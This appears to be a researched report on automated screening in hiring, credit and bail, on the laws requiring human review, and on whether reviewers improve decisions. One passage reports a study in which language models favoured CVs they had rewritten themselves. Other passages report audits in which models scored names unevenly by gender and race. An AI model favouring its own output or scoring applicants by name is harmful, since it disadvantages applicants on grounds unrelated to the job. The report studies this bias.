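Employers reject many applicants on their CVs before any interview, so a model trained on past hiring decisions has data on results only for people whom recruiters let through. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, tested such a model in a field experiment on white-collar hiring. The employer interviewed some of the applicants the model selected, whether or not its own screeners would have done so. The additional applicants selected by the model did better in interviews, accepted offers more often and were more productive once hired.

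Cowgill's explanation is that inconsistent recruiters produce useful data. If recruiters always rejected people from little-known universities, a model would never learn how those people perform. If recruiters sometimes let one through because they were tired or in a good mood, the model can learn that these exceptions did well and start recommending similar applicants. A consistent prejudice is therefore harder for a model to correct than an erratic one. The experiment let software overrule people, so it provides little evidence about managers who override test scores.

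Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, proposed that employers should create such exceptions deliberately. Their algorithm adds a bonus to an applicant's score when it has seen few similar people. For example, the employer may have interviewed 200 people from a familiar university and hired 30% of them, but only four from a small college, of whom it hired one. A conventional model prefers the familiar university, at 30% to 25%. An exploring model adds a margin for uncertainty, which in the simplest version is one standard error:

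score = r + √[r(1 − r) / n]

Here r is the success rate so far and n is the number of people interviewed. The university scores 0.30 + 0.03, or 0.33, and the college scores 0.25 + 0.22, or 0.47, so the college's next applicant gets an interview. If the employer goes on to interview 40 people from the college and still hires 25% of them, the margin shrinks to 0.07 and the score to 0.32. The model then picks the university again, this time with more evidence about the college's applicants.

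Li and colleagues simulated how different algorithms would have chosen from a company's past applications. According to Avery and colleagues' summary, the algorithms would have picked people with more hiring potential than those the recruiters picked. The version designed to explore also selected more Black and Hispanic applicants, whereas a conventional model improved the success rate but selected fewer. The main measure of success was whether an applicant would have been hired after an interview, so the study shows that software can anticipate interviewers' decisions but provides much less evidence about who would have done the job best. A drawback of exploration is that the employer has to interview some people it expects to turn down.

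### Language models as CV readers

Experiments with older CV models are a poor guide to language models, which an employer can use to score CVs without training them on its own hiring records. Researchers usually test these systems with an audit, in which they change one detail of a CV, such as the name, and see whether the score changes. Avery and colleagues describe research on bias in CV screening software as mixed, and the direction of the bias seems to depend on the model and the group.

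*Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how several models scored about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned names. The models scored women slightly higher than men with similar qualifications, and scored Black men lower. The researchers estimated that these differences would change an applicant's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points. An effect of that size would be easy to miss in one vacancy, but it would affect many applicants if thousands of employers used the same few models.

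*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that language models also tended to favour CVs they had rewritten over versions written by people. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own CVs. If real employers' systems behave this way, applicants can gain a large advantage, unrelated to their ability to do the job, by guessing which model the employer uses.

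Audits like these can show that a model responds to things it should ignore, such as a name or a writing style. But a model that gave every applicant the same score would pass every audit and still be useless for hiring. To find out whether a language model picks good employees, an employer would have to hire some of the applicants it scored low and compare their work with that of applicants it scored high.

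## When does the law require a person to decide or review?

The law seldom requires a person to decide who gets a loan or a job interview. More often, it lets an applicant ask for human review after an automated rejection. American credit law entitles the applicant only to the reasons for the rejection. Outside the courts, the strictest rules protect people who already have work. Under EU law, a person must decide whether to suspend or remove a driver from a platform. From July 2027, a California employer that relies mainly on software to dismiss someone will need a person to check the decision first.

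### Bans on solely automated decisions

The broadest ban is in Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention. The EU's Court of Justice treats this right as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody objects.

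The exceptions are wide. A company may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person affected, if she explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let her state her view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. A national law that authorises automation must include its own suitable safeguards.

Much depends on what counts as necessary. Guidelines that EU regulators adopted in 2018 give the example of an employer with tens of thousands of applications, which may need software to sift out irrelevant ones before anyone can draw up a shortlist. An employer with 40 applicants would struggle to make that argument. It could ask for consent instead, but consent must be freely given, and an applicant may fear that she won't get the job if she refuses.

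In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. A bank with plenty of underwriters could then let software refuse applications, though applicants would keep their right to human intervention. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, has planned a joint action on recruitment for 2027.

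In the *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned someone who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, gave the lender a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, however, a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

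Without this ruling, the applicant could have struggled to get an explanation, because the lender did not know how the bureau had calculated the score and the bureau would have said that it had not decided anything. But the judgment does not specify how strongly a lender must rely on the score. A lender that refuses 98 of every 100 low-scoring applicants clearly relies on it enough, while one that looks into their incomes and lends to 40 of them probably does not. The same reasoning might apply to a company whose rankings determine which job applicants a recruiter sees, but the case concerned only credit.

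A separate EU directive for police and criminal courts bans solely automated decisions that harm someone's legal position, unless a law authorises them and provides at least a right to human intervention. American limits are more piecemeal. Under *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin judges may not let a COMPAS score determine a sentence, and a California bill would stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI.

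### Removing a driver or dismissing an employee

Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, a person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, and any other decision that would harm the worker as much. This rule protects self-employed drivers as well as employees, and it does not have the GDPR's exceptions for contracts and consent. A worker can also ask the platform to review the decision, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law.

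Under the EU Platform Work Directive, a person must make the decision to suspend a driver's account, so a platform whose software wrongly suspended a driver could not defend itself by pointing to a later review that restored the account. The Dutch regulator fined Uber under the GDPR, and the decisions it examined were made before the directive existed.

California's SB 947, which became law on 30 September 2026, covers discipline and dismissal but not hiring. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. An employer that relies primarily on the system's output must have a person corroborate the decision. If the reviewer can't corroborate it, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend,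 But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) notes that it applies to public and private employers of any size.

The reviewer may use the same data that produced the output, which could weaken the check. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing an employee because he packed too few parcels. The reviewer could confirm the count and approve the dismissal without learning that he had spent the month training two new colleagues. The law lets her consult managers' evaluations, personnel files and witnesses, but doesn't require her to. If she hears about the training, she could reject the output as misleading.

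An employer that relied primarily on software must tell the employee so in writing when it announces the decision. It must also confirm that a person corroborated the output and name someone the employee can contact. If the state brings a case and shows that the employer used such software, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. This matters because the employee can't see how the manager reached the decision. The penalty is only $500 per violation, though whoever brings the case can also ask for punitive damages.

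Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. Earlier versions would have let workers sue for damages, covered account deactivations as well as dismissals, and given workers a copy of the past 12 months of data behind a decision. The final version gives employees only a description of their data and leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. It probably doesn't protect drivers who are genuinely self-employed.

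### A second look on request

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it in February 2026, when the relevant part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 came into force. British lenders and employers may now use software alone for most significant decisions. They still need a general legal basis for using someone's data, but the decisions no longer have to fit one of the three exceptions. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

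In return, the company must tell the person about the decision, let her respond and challenge it, and provide human intervention if she asks. If a lender's software refuses her a loan because of a stranger's missed payment, she can ask for someone to look at it, but the refusal stands in the meantime. To ask for this, she has to know that software made the decision, and the ICO found that employers' privacy notices often don't make this clear.

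Colorado will have a similar system from 1 January 2027. *Senate Bill 26-189* covers lending, employment, housing, insurance, health care, education and public benefits. If software materially influences a decision against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's part in it. The person can then ask how to correct wrong information about them, but has no right to correct the score or prediction itself.

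She can also ask for "meaningful human review". Under the law's definition, the reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and training in how to review it. The reviewer must consider the available relevant primary evidence, which in hiring would presumably include the CV or the recorded interview. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the system's limitations and the main factors behind its output, and must not default to that output.

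The state's Department of Law adopted more detailed rules on 19 November 2026. They give a company 10 days to confirm a request for human review and 45 days to complete the review, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters. AI "may not assist" in the review, so an employer can't have a language model check another model's rejection.

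A company must provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* lists the factors, including harm to the person, cost, technical feasibility and whether qualified staff are available. A company that refuses a review on these grounds must support its decision with specific evidence.

Large-scale hiring will test this limit. In the earlier example, software alone rejected 1,940 of the 2,000 applicants for ten trainee jobs. If a tenth of them asked for a review and each review took 20 minutes, the company would need about 65 hours. It might argue that this is too much for ten vacancies, while an applicant could reply that automation had saved the company far more time than that. Reviewing all 1,940 rejections would take nearly 650 hours, which helps explain why legislators might prefer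 to require applicants to request a review.

Colorado cannot yet enforce the law, which xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging in federal court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days after the final rules are adopted to ask the court to block the law. The Attorney General, who alone can enforce the law, cannot do so until 14 days after the court rules on that request. Companies have 60 days to fix a violation.

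Businesses have also asked for more time to comply. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce before the rules were adopted, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least 12 months. The department had said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objected that such a statement doesn't bind the state later.

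### California applicants may get no reviewer

California's privacy regulator has written separate rules on automated decisions that take effect on 1 January 2027. They generally apply to businesses with annual revenue above $26.6 million and to those that process large amounts of personal data. An employer that uses software to make decisions without meaningful human involvement must assess the risks, tell people before using it and, in principle, let them opt out (Argento, Gordon and Ray, *California's Long-Awaited Final Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Create New Compliance Challenges*).

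The right to opt out has large exceptions. For promotions, demotions, suspensions and dismissals, an employer can refuse a request if it offers an appeal to a person who has the authority to change the decision and considers what the employee submits. For hiring, pay and work assignments, it can refuse without offering an appeal if it ensures that the software works as intended and does not discriminate.

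A rejected applicant could therefore have no way to avoid the software and nobody to appeal to. She can still ask what the system's output was, how the system used her information and what the employer did with the output. The answers might help her find a mistake, but the rules do not require the employer to reconsider her.

The rules also cover lending. According to the National Law Review, they can apply to a basic credit scoring system if it influences important decisions without real human review. But California's privacy law excludes much of the personal data that lenders handle under federal financial privacy law, so many loan decisions may fall outside the rules. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) also warns in *A view from DC* that limits in the underlying privacy law may exclude many automated systems.

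### How much human involvement is enough?

In the EU, Britain and California, a company can avoid many of the duties on automated decisions if a person takes a real part in them. Each has a test to stop companies from using a person as a formality. The EU regulators' 2018 guidelines rule out a "token gesture" and require the person to consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. California's privacy rules require the person to know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and be able to make or change the decision on that basis.

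Under British law, companies judging whether there was meaningful human involvement in a decision must consider how far it relied on profiling, which means using personal data to predict or assess things about someone. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. In its draft guidance, the ICO looks at what the reviewer does in practice, so it is not enough that a manager can change a rejection if they only glance at it.

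Under these tests, a company can lawfully either have a person properly review each case before the decision, or automate the decision and accept the duties that follow. Argento and colleagues suggest that review may be practical when a manager assesses individual employees, but not when software ranks thousands of applicants for a few jobs. If employers choose to automate that ranking, the law will protect people least in the part of hiring where automated rejection is most common.

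Colorado's law has no general exemption for decisions that a person reviews, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026). The law applies if the software's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The adopted rules also presume that a score, rank or recommendation materially influenced the decision if the employer reviewed it before or while making the decision.

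Staney quotes an example from the rules in which a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each one's AI score. The state presumes that the score mattered, but the manager can probably rebut this. She would need to show that she independently considered substantial other information and had enough time, expertise and authority. A decision that went against the software also counts in her favour. If she simply hires the top-ranked candidate, she has no evidence to rebut the presumption.

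Hiding the scores from the manager might not solve the employer's problem, because software can also have a material influence by filtering or narrowing the information used in the decision, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026). For example, a manager who never sees a score may be choosing from 60 applicants because software removed the other 1,940.

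An October draft applied the presumption only when the decision also matched the output, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus*. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that speakers at a hearing later that month disagreed about what should happen when the software and an independent reviewer reach the same answer. Some wanted the state to look at how much the person relied on the software, while others supported the presumption.

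CCIA (2026), a technology industry group, argues that Colorado's threshold is much lower than California's and could disrupt routine employment decisions. California's threshold is met only when software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. CCIA has a point, since an employer in Colorado may have to keep evidence about a score that didn't affect the decision. But an applicant has no way to prove that a score influenced the manager. Only the employer can record what the manager read and how long she spent on it, so it makes sense to require the employer to produce that evidence.

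Other states use different tests for which software their laws cover. Connecticut's employment law, in force since 1 October 2026, applies when software is a "substantial factor" in a decision, according to the National Law Review. California's employment discrimination rules have applied since October 2025 and cover software that merely helps a person decide. They prohibit discrimination but do not require a human reviewer. If an employer recruits in several states, the same manager's review could therefore take its software outside one law but not another.

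Colorado also excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review. A language model that summarises a loan file might therefore fall outside the law, even if its summary omits something important. The law would apply if the same model scored the file out of ten and the score affected the decision.

### A duty to design for oversight

The EU's AI Act classes software as high-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness, screens job applicants, helps decide promotions or dismissals, or helps judges research and interpret facts and law. The company that builds a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it.

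The bank or employer using the system must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for these uses.

The Act does not generally require the overseer to examine each case before the decision takes effect. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, where two people normally have to verify the result. A lender that makes 5,000 decisions a day might have one employee watching for unusual patterns. She could stop the system if refusals suddenly doubled, but she would probably not notice that one applicant's file contained a stranger's missed payment.

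That applicant still has her rights under the GDPR, which applies alongside the AI Act. An overseer under the AI Act can stop a fault that affects thousands of people, while a reviewer under the GDPR can correct a mistake in one person's file. For courts, the AI Act's preamble states that the final decision must remain a human activity, but a preamble is not binding by itself.

### Reasons without a reviewer

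American federal credit law lets lenders fully automate refusals. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It cannot just say that she failed to reach the required score. These rules apply whether a person or software made the decision.

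If the lender used a credit bureau's report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to name the bureau and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute any mistakes. Suppose software rejects her application because her report wrongly includes a stranger's missed payment. The notice lists missed payments as a reason, so she checks her report, finds the error and disputes it. The bureau, which normally has 30 days to investigate, removes the missed payment. She can then apply again, but the first lender does not have to reconsider her application.

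The federal notice works fairly well when the credit file is wrong, because the applicant can see the mistake and knows where to report it. It helps less when the facts are right but lead the model to a wrong result. A self-employed builder might learn that the lender refused him because of his low income last year, but he has no right to explain to an underwriter that he spent three months recovering from an operation. From January, Colorado's law would let him ask for that conversation. The state will accept a lender's federal notice in place of the state notice only if it also meets the state's requirements.

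EU law requires a fuller explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into the result. She had to be able to understand it, so sending her a complex formula would not be enough.

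The court suggested that a company could explain how a change in the person's data would have changed the result. On the scorecard used earlier, the lender might tell the applicant who scored 546 that he would have scored 581 without last year's missed payment, passing the 550 needed for automatic approval, so he would know which fact to check. If a company says a full explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's.

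An explanation can help someone decide whether to ask for a review and gives the reviewer something specific to examine, but it does not change the original decision by itself.

### Two lawsuits over hiring software

American job applicants are using older laws to challenge hiring software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's software and was rejected every time, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after applying. He claims the software discriminated by race, age and disability.

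Workday argued that employers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the main claims continue, reasoning that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated part of the screening to its software. In May 2025, she allowed Mobley to pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

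Discrimination law does not require a human reviewer, and an employer can violate it with or without one. But if Mobley's theory succeeds, a software company could share responsibility for rejections that it now attributes entirely to its customers. The company would then have a reason to care whether its customers have people review applicants.

In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in California in January 2026, two job applicants are suing under the law on credit reports, which also covers some reports that employers use in hiring. They say that, without their knowledge, the recruitment software company Eightfold compiled information about them and rated their fit for a job from 0 to 5. They argue that these ratings are legally consumer reports, much like background checks.

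If a court agrees, employers would have to get an applicant's permission before using such a rating, and give her a copy before rejecting her because of it. She could then correct a wrong job title or add a missing qualification while she still had a chance of getting the job. This would be earlier than Colorado's review, which comes after the rejection, but the employer would not be required to have anyone reconsider her application.

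From 1 January 2027, a Delaware statute will place duties on companies that provide reports about people for use in significant decisions. These duties apply whether or not the decision involves technology, according to the National Law Review.

### Who must review, and when

The table leaves out the duty to give reasons, except where it is the only one.

| Place and decision | Who must review? | When? | With what power? |
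|---|---|---|---|
| EU, loans and hiring (GDPR) | Someone at the lender or employer | Before the decision; under the contract and consent exceptions, afterwards on request | To change the decision |
| EU, loans and hiring (AI Act, from 2 December 2027) | Trained staff of the company using the system | While the system is in use, but not necessarily in each case | To override the output or stop the system |
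| EU, platform workers | Someone at the platform | Before a suspension or removal, and again on request | To make the decision and reverse it |
| UK, loans and hiring | Someone at the lender or employer | On request, after an automated decision | To change the decision |
| US federal law, loans | Nobody; the lender must give reasons | Not required | None |
| California, hiring (privacy rules, from 1 January 2027) | Nobody, if the software works as intended and does not discriminate | Not required | None |
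| California, dismissal (SB 947, from 1 July 2027) | A person chosen by the employer | Before a decision that relies mainly on software | To stop the employer using the output |
| Colorado, loans and hiring (from 1 January 2027, with enforcement on hold) | A trained person chosen by the company | On request, within 45 days, if commercially reasonable | To approve, change or override the decision |
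| Wisconsin, sentencing with COMPAS | The judge | Before the sentence | To set the sentence, with reasons other than the score |

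## Does human review improve the decisions?

Human review often improves decisions very little, and sometimes makes them worse. In a randomised trial of a court risk score in one American city, judges made about as many mistakes with the score as without it. In another city, most bail judges did worse than an algorithm when they overruled it, though a minority did better. Reviewers tend to help when they know something relevant that the software doesn't, or when the software is wrong so often that almost any check would improve the decisions.

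### What a reviewer has to get right

Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer reads every case and corrects half of the wrong decisions, but she also overturns 5% of the 900 correct ones. She fixes 50 mistakes and adds 45, so the total falls from 100 to 95. If she overturned 6% of the correct decisions instead, she would add 54 mistakes and the total would rise to 104.

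The general formula is

net gain = c × E − f × (N − E)

N is the number of decisions, and E is the number the software gets wrong. The reviewer corrects a share c of the wrong decisions and overturns a share f of the correct ones. Her review leaves the number of errors unchanged when c / f equals (N − E) / E. In this example that ratio is 900 / 100, so to reduce errors she has to be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a correct one.

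The better the software, the harder this becomes:

| Share of software's decisions that are wrong | How many times likelier she must be to overturn a wrong decision | Limit on correct decisions overturned, if she corrects half the wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 30% | 2.3 | 21% |
| 10% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 2% | 49 | 1% |

The same reviewer could therefore improve poor software and make good software worse.

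At ten minutes a case, reviewing all 1,000 cases takes 167 hours and reduces the number of mistakes by only five. The reviewer would do better with a referral band if the software's mistakes were concentrated there. Suppose the band holds 200 borderline cases, including 60 of the 100 mistakes. She corrects 30 of those mistakes and overturns seven of the 140 correct decisions, for a gain of 23. In the other 800 cases, she corrects 20 mistakes and overturns 38 correct decisions, for a loss of 18. Reviewing only the band therefore reduces mistakes by 23 instead of five, in a fifth of the time.

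This assumes that the reviewer judges borderline cases as well as easy ones. The car-loan experiment by Jansen and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that, because the underwriters' results got worse as loans became riskier and more complex.

The formula also counts every mistake equally, though a court might consider needless jail worse than a missed hearing. A review that spared 50 people needless jail but led to 45 missed hearings would rate the same as one that prevented 50 missed hearings by jailing 45 people needlessly, even if the court would welcome only the first.

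### The Wisconsin trial

The best test of a court risk score is a randomised trial that began in Dane County, Wisconsin, in 2017. It tested the PSA, the nine-factor bail tool. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. In a random half of the cases, the judge received the PSA scores and a recommendation to set cash bail or to release the defendant on a signature, without a deposit. In the other half, the judge decided without them.

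Random assignment let the researchers estimate the difference in mistakes between the two halves without knowing the total in either. The totals are unknown because nobody knows what the defendants given cash bail would have done if released on a signature. Suppose each half has 1,000 defendants. Without the score, judges release 700 on a signature, of whom 560 stay out of trouble and 140 offend. With the score, they release 720, of whom 575 stay out of trouble and 145 offend. Since defendants were assigned by chance, about the same number in each half would have stayed out of trouble if released. The judges with the score released 15 more of these people, so they set about 15 fewer needless bails. They also released five more people who offended, so they made about ten fewer mistakes overall.

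The score changed some of the judges' decisions, but not many:

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the tool's recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Tool recommended cash bail, judge released on a signature | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Tool recommended release on a signature, judge set cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time. Judges who had not seen them agreed with them nearly as often. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points.

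The judges' error rates did not change significantly for missed hearings, new crimes or new violent crimes. They also did not change significantly for men or women, or for white or non-white defendants. The judges did not become noticeably better at choosing which recommendations to reject. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that an earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found no significant effect.

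One reason may be that the tool alone did worse than the judges, so following it more often might have made their decisions worse. The 1,891 cases are also interim data, about 40% of the trial's total, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present their results as an illustration of their method. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely but can't rule out a small one.

The researchers also looked for cases in which showing the score would help. The best simple rule they found was to show it only when the defendant had the violence flag and fairly high scores for missed hearings and new arrests. For new crimes, this rule would have led to about ten fewer mistakes per 1,000 cases than never showing the score. It partly fits the evidence from New York, where judges' clearest mistakes involved the safest and riskiest defendants.

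### The same tool in Utah

A larger trial of the PSA in four Utah counties shows why it can be hard to tell whether a score improved decisions. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied 9,855 first arrests. The judges made their initial decisions without a hearing. They read the charges and a sworn police statement, could search the defendant's criminal record online, and saw the PSA report in a random half of the cases.

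The tool was harsher than the judges in Wisconsin but more lenient than them in Utah. In 52.7% of all cases without the report, Utah judges set cash bail when the tool recommended release without it. With the report, that share fell to 46.1%, and the share of all defendants released without cash bail rose from about 18% to about 24%.

Whether this was an improvement depends on how much harm cash bail does. Imai and colleagues compared the two sets of decisions using a range of values for the harm from bail, the harm from a new crime, and the regret a judge might feel about setting bail for someone who would have behaved well without it. The more harm they assigned to cash bail, the more often the decisions made with the PSA were better. For some combinations of values, they could not tell from the data which set was better.

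They also point out that a risk score predicts only what a defendant will do if the judge does not intervene. Suppose two defendants each have a 40% chance of missing court. The first forgets appointments and would forget this one even if he had paid bail. The second can afford a deposit and would turn up to get it back, so cash bail helps only with him. A few days in jail might make a third defendant lose his job and become more likely to commit a new crime. A judge who rejects the recommendation for one of these people may be right even if the predicted risk is accurate.

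To estimate these effects, Imai and colleagues had to assume they knew everything relevant that the judges knew. This assumption is more plausible in Utah than in most courts, because the researchers obtained the police statements and there was no hearing where a judge could notice something else.

### Judges who override well

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges who could overrule an algorithm. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most did no better than if they had picked which recommendations to override at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The data come from one American city and begin in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

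Random overrides make decisions worse overall if the algorithm is right more than half the time. If 80 of every 100 recommendations are correct and a judge reverses ten at random, she will correct two mistakes and create eight, on average.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe how the researchers looked for differences between the two groups of judges by collecting details from the case reports that the algorithm did not use, such as a defendant's homelessness or aggravating circumstances. Adding these details made the decisions of the judges who beat the algorithm easier to predict, which suggests that those judges were using them. Those judges were much less likely than the others to release people with aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult.

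The less successful judges more often jailed people with an address in another state. This was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct, though a judge might understandably expect such a person not to come back. Both groups probably looked beyond the score but differed in how well the extra facts they relied on predicted misconduct.

The study included only 62 judges, so the successful tenth is about six people. Before giving judges like these more freedom, a court would need enough of their past decisions to distinguish skill from luck. It could more easily tell each judge how people behaved after that judge released them against the algorithm's advice.

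### Virginia and Kentucky

Judges sometimes overrule a risk score because they have goals other than reducing crime. Since 2003, judges in Virginia have received scores that identify lower-risk people convicted of certain felonies, so that they can consider alternatives to prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that the scores affected sentences but did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration rates. Sentences became longer for people with high scores and shorter for people with low scores, so the changes partly cancelled out.

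Judges were often lenient with young defendants despite their high scores, perhaps because many people think young people are less to blame for their crimes. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges also deviated toward longer sentences for Black defendants, which is much harder to justify.

In a simulation, if Virginia judges had followed every recommendation, incarceration would have fallen, sentences would have been shorter, and reoffending would have risen slightly. That is close to what the state's legislators wanted. But the simulation assumed that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges had correctly identified and imprisoned some of the more dangerous people, following every recommendation would have increased reoffending by more than the simulation estimated.

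An earlier version of the study by Stevenson and Doleac found that judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Many may not have known the tool well. In a survey of Virginia judges cited in Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018), only 29% said they were "very familiar" with it, while 22% were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar.

The effect also faded in Kentucky, which passed a law in 2011 requiring judges to consider risk scores when setting bail. A 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson found that judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly and the changes wore off as judges returned to their old habits. The American Judges Association's *Are There Lessons to Be Learned in Kentucky and Virginia?* (2018) quotes her and Doleac as concluding that the effects of these tools "depend crucially on how judges use them".

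Albright found a stronger response in borderline bail cases, where lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Her earlier work on Kentucky found that judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation and set harsher terms for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. These overrides made the racial gap wider than it would have been under the recommendations alone.

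Viljoen and colleagues' (2019) review of 22 observational studies is more favourable to risk scores. It found that courts and agencies locked up fewer people after adopting the scores, with an odds ratio of 0.63. At that ratio, a court that had been jailing 50 of every 100 people would jail about 39. Reoffending also fell slightly. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, partly because places often adopt a risk score as part of a wider effort to jail fewer people. The score's effect is therefore hard to separate from that of the other changes, so the randomised trials deserve more weight.

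### Lenders and hiring managers

In at least one experiment, lenders got better results when they could adjust an automated assessment. Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) worked with a company whose software helped businesses decide how much credit to give their customers. They randomly gave some lenders a slider for adjusting the software's assessment, while others had to use the assessment unchanged.

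This result is compatible with the car-loan experiment, in which software alone beat underwriters alone, because the lenders with the slider started from the software's assessment and changed it where they thought they knew better. For example, a supplier may know that a customer has won a large contract before it appears in the customer's accounts. A car-loan underwriter seldom knows the applicant this well, so lenders in consumer credit might gain less from a slider.

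In hiring, the best-known evidence suggests that decisions get worse when managers override a test. The economists Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied a job test at 15 companies with many low-paid service workers. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. Carrier Management (2015) reports that the more often managers went against the test, the less likely their hires were to stay.

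Comparing all greens with all yellows would show only that the test predicts who stays, so the researchers looked at cases in which a manager hired a yellow while greens were available and later hired those greens for other openings. The greens who had been passed over stayed about 8% longer than the yellows. The median worker in these jobs stayed about three months, so the difference is only about a week, but it adds up for a company that hires tens of thousands of people. If managers had been spotting good applicants whom the test underrated, the yellows they chose should have stayed at least as long as the greens.

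Where Hoffman and colleagues had data on output, they found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive workers, which could have made up for those workers leaving sooner. Still, a manager can have goals that output and length of stay don't measure, such as finding someone who gets on with a difficult team.

The experiments differ too much to show that lenders have better judgement than hiring managers. Lenders could use the slider to adjust an assessment by degrees, while hiring managers chose whether to take the green applicant. A business lender also learns within months whether a customer has paid, but a hiring manager never sees how an applicant she passed over would have done. That feedback may have helped the lenders learn when their own information was worth using.

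### Michigan's fraud findings

Human review looks much more useful when the software is very bad. In October 2013, Michigan began using a system called MiDAS to detect fraud in unemployment claims. It looked for conflicts between workers' and employers' reports and, in many cases, decided by itself that a worker had committed fraud. The worker then had to repay the benefits and could owe a penalty of four times that amount.

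Some of the conflicts came from how the system handled wages. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 over January and February, lost her job, and claimed benefits in March. Her employer reported the $6,500 for the whole quarter. If the software spread it evenly over 13 weeks, she would appear to have earned $500 a week in March while claiming to be out of work. A clerk could have cleared this up in minutes by phoning the employer.

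The state later reviewed the fraud findings issued up to August 2015. About 85% of the 40,195 findings the system made alone were wrong, compared with about 44% of the 22,589 in which staff played some part. A widely quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier review of 22,427 automated findings.

The difference between 85% and 44% suggests that staff helped, but it doesn't measure how much. Michigan did not assign cases to staff at random, and staff may have worked on the ones with stronger evidence of fraud. "Some part" could also mean anything from a full investigation to a brief check.

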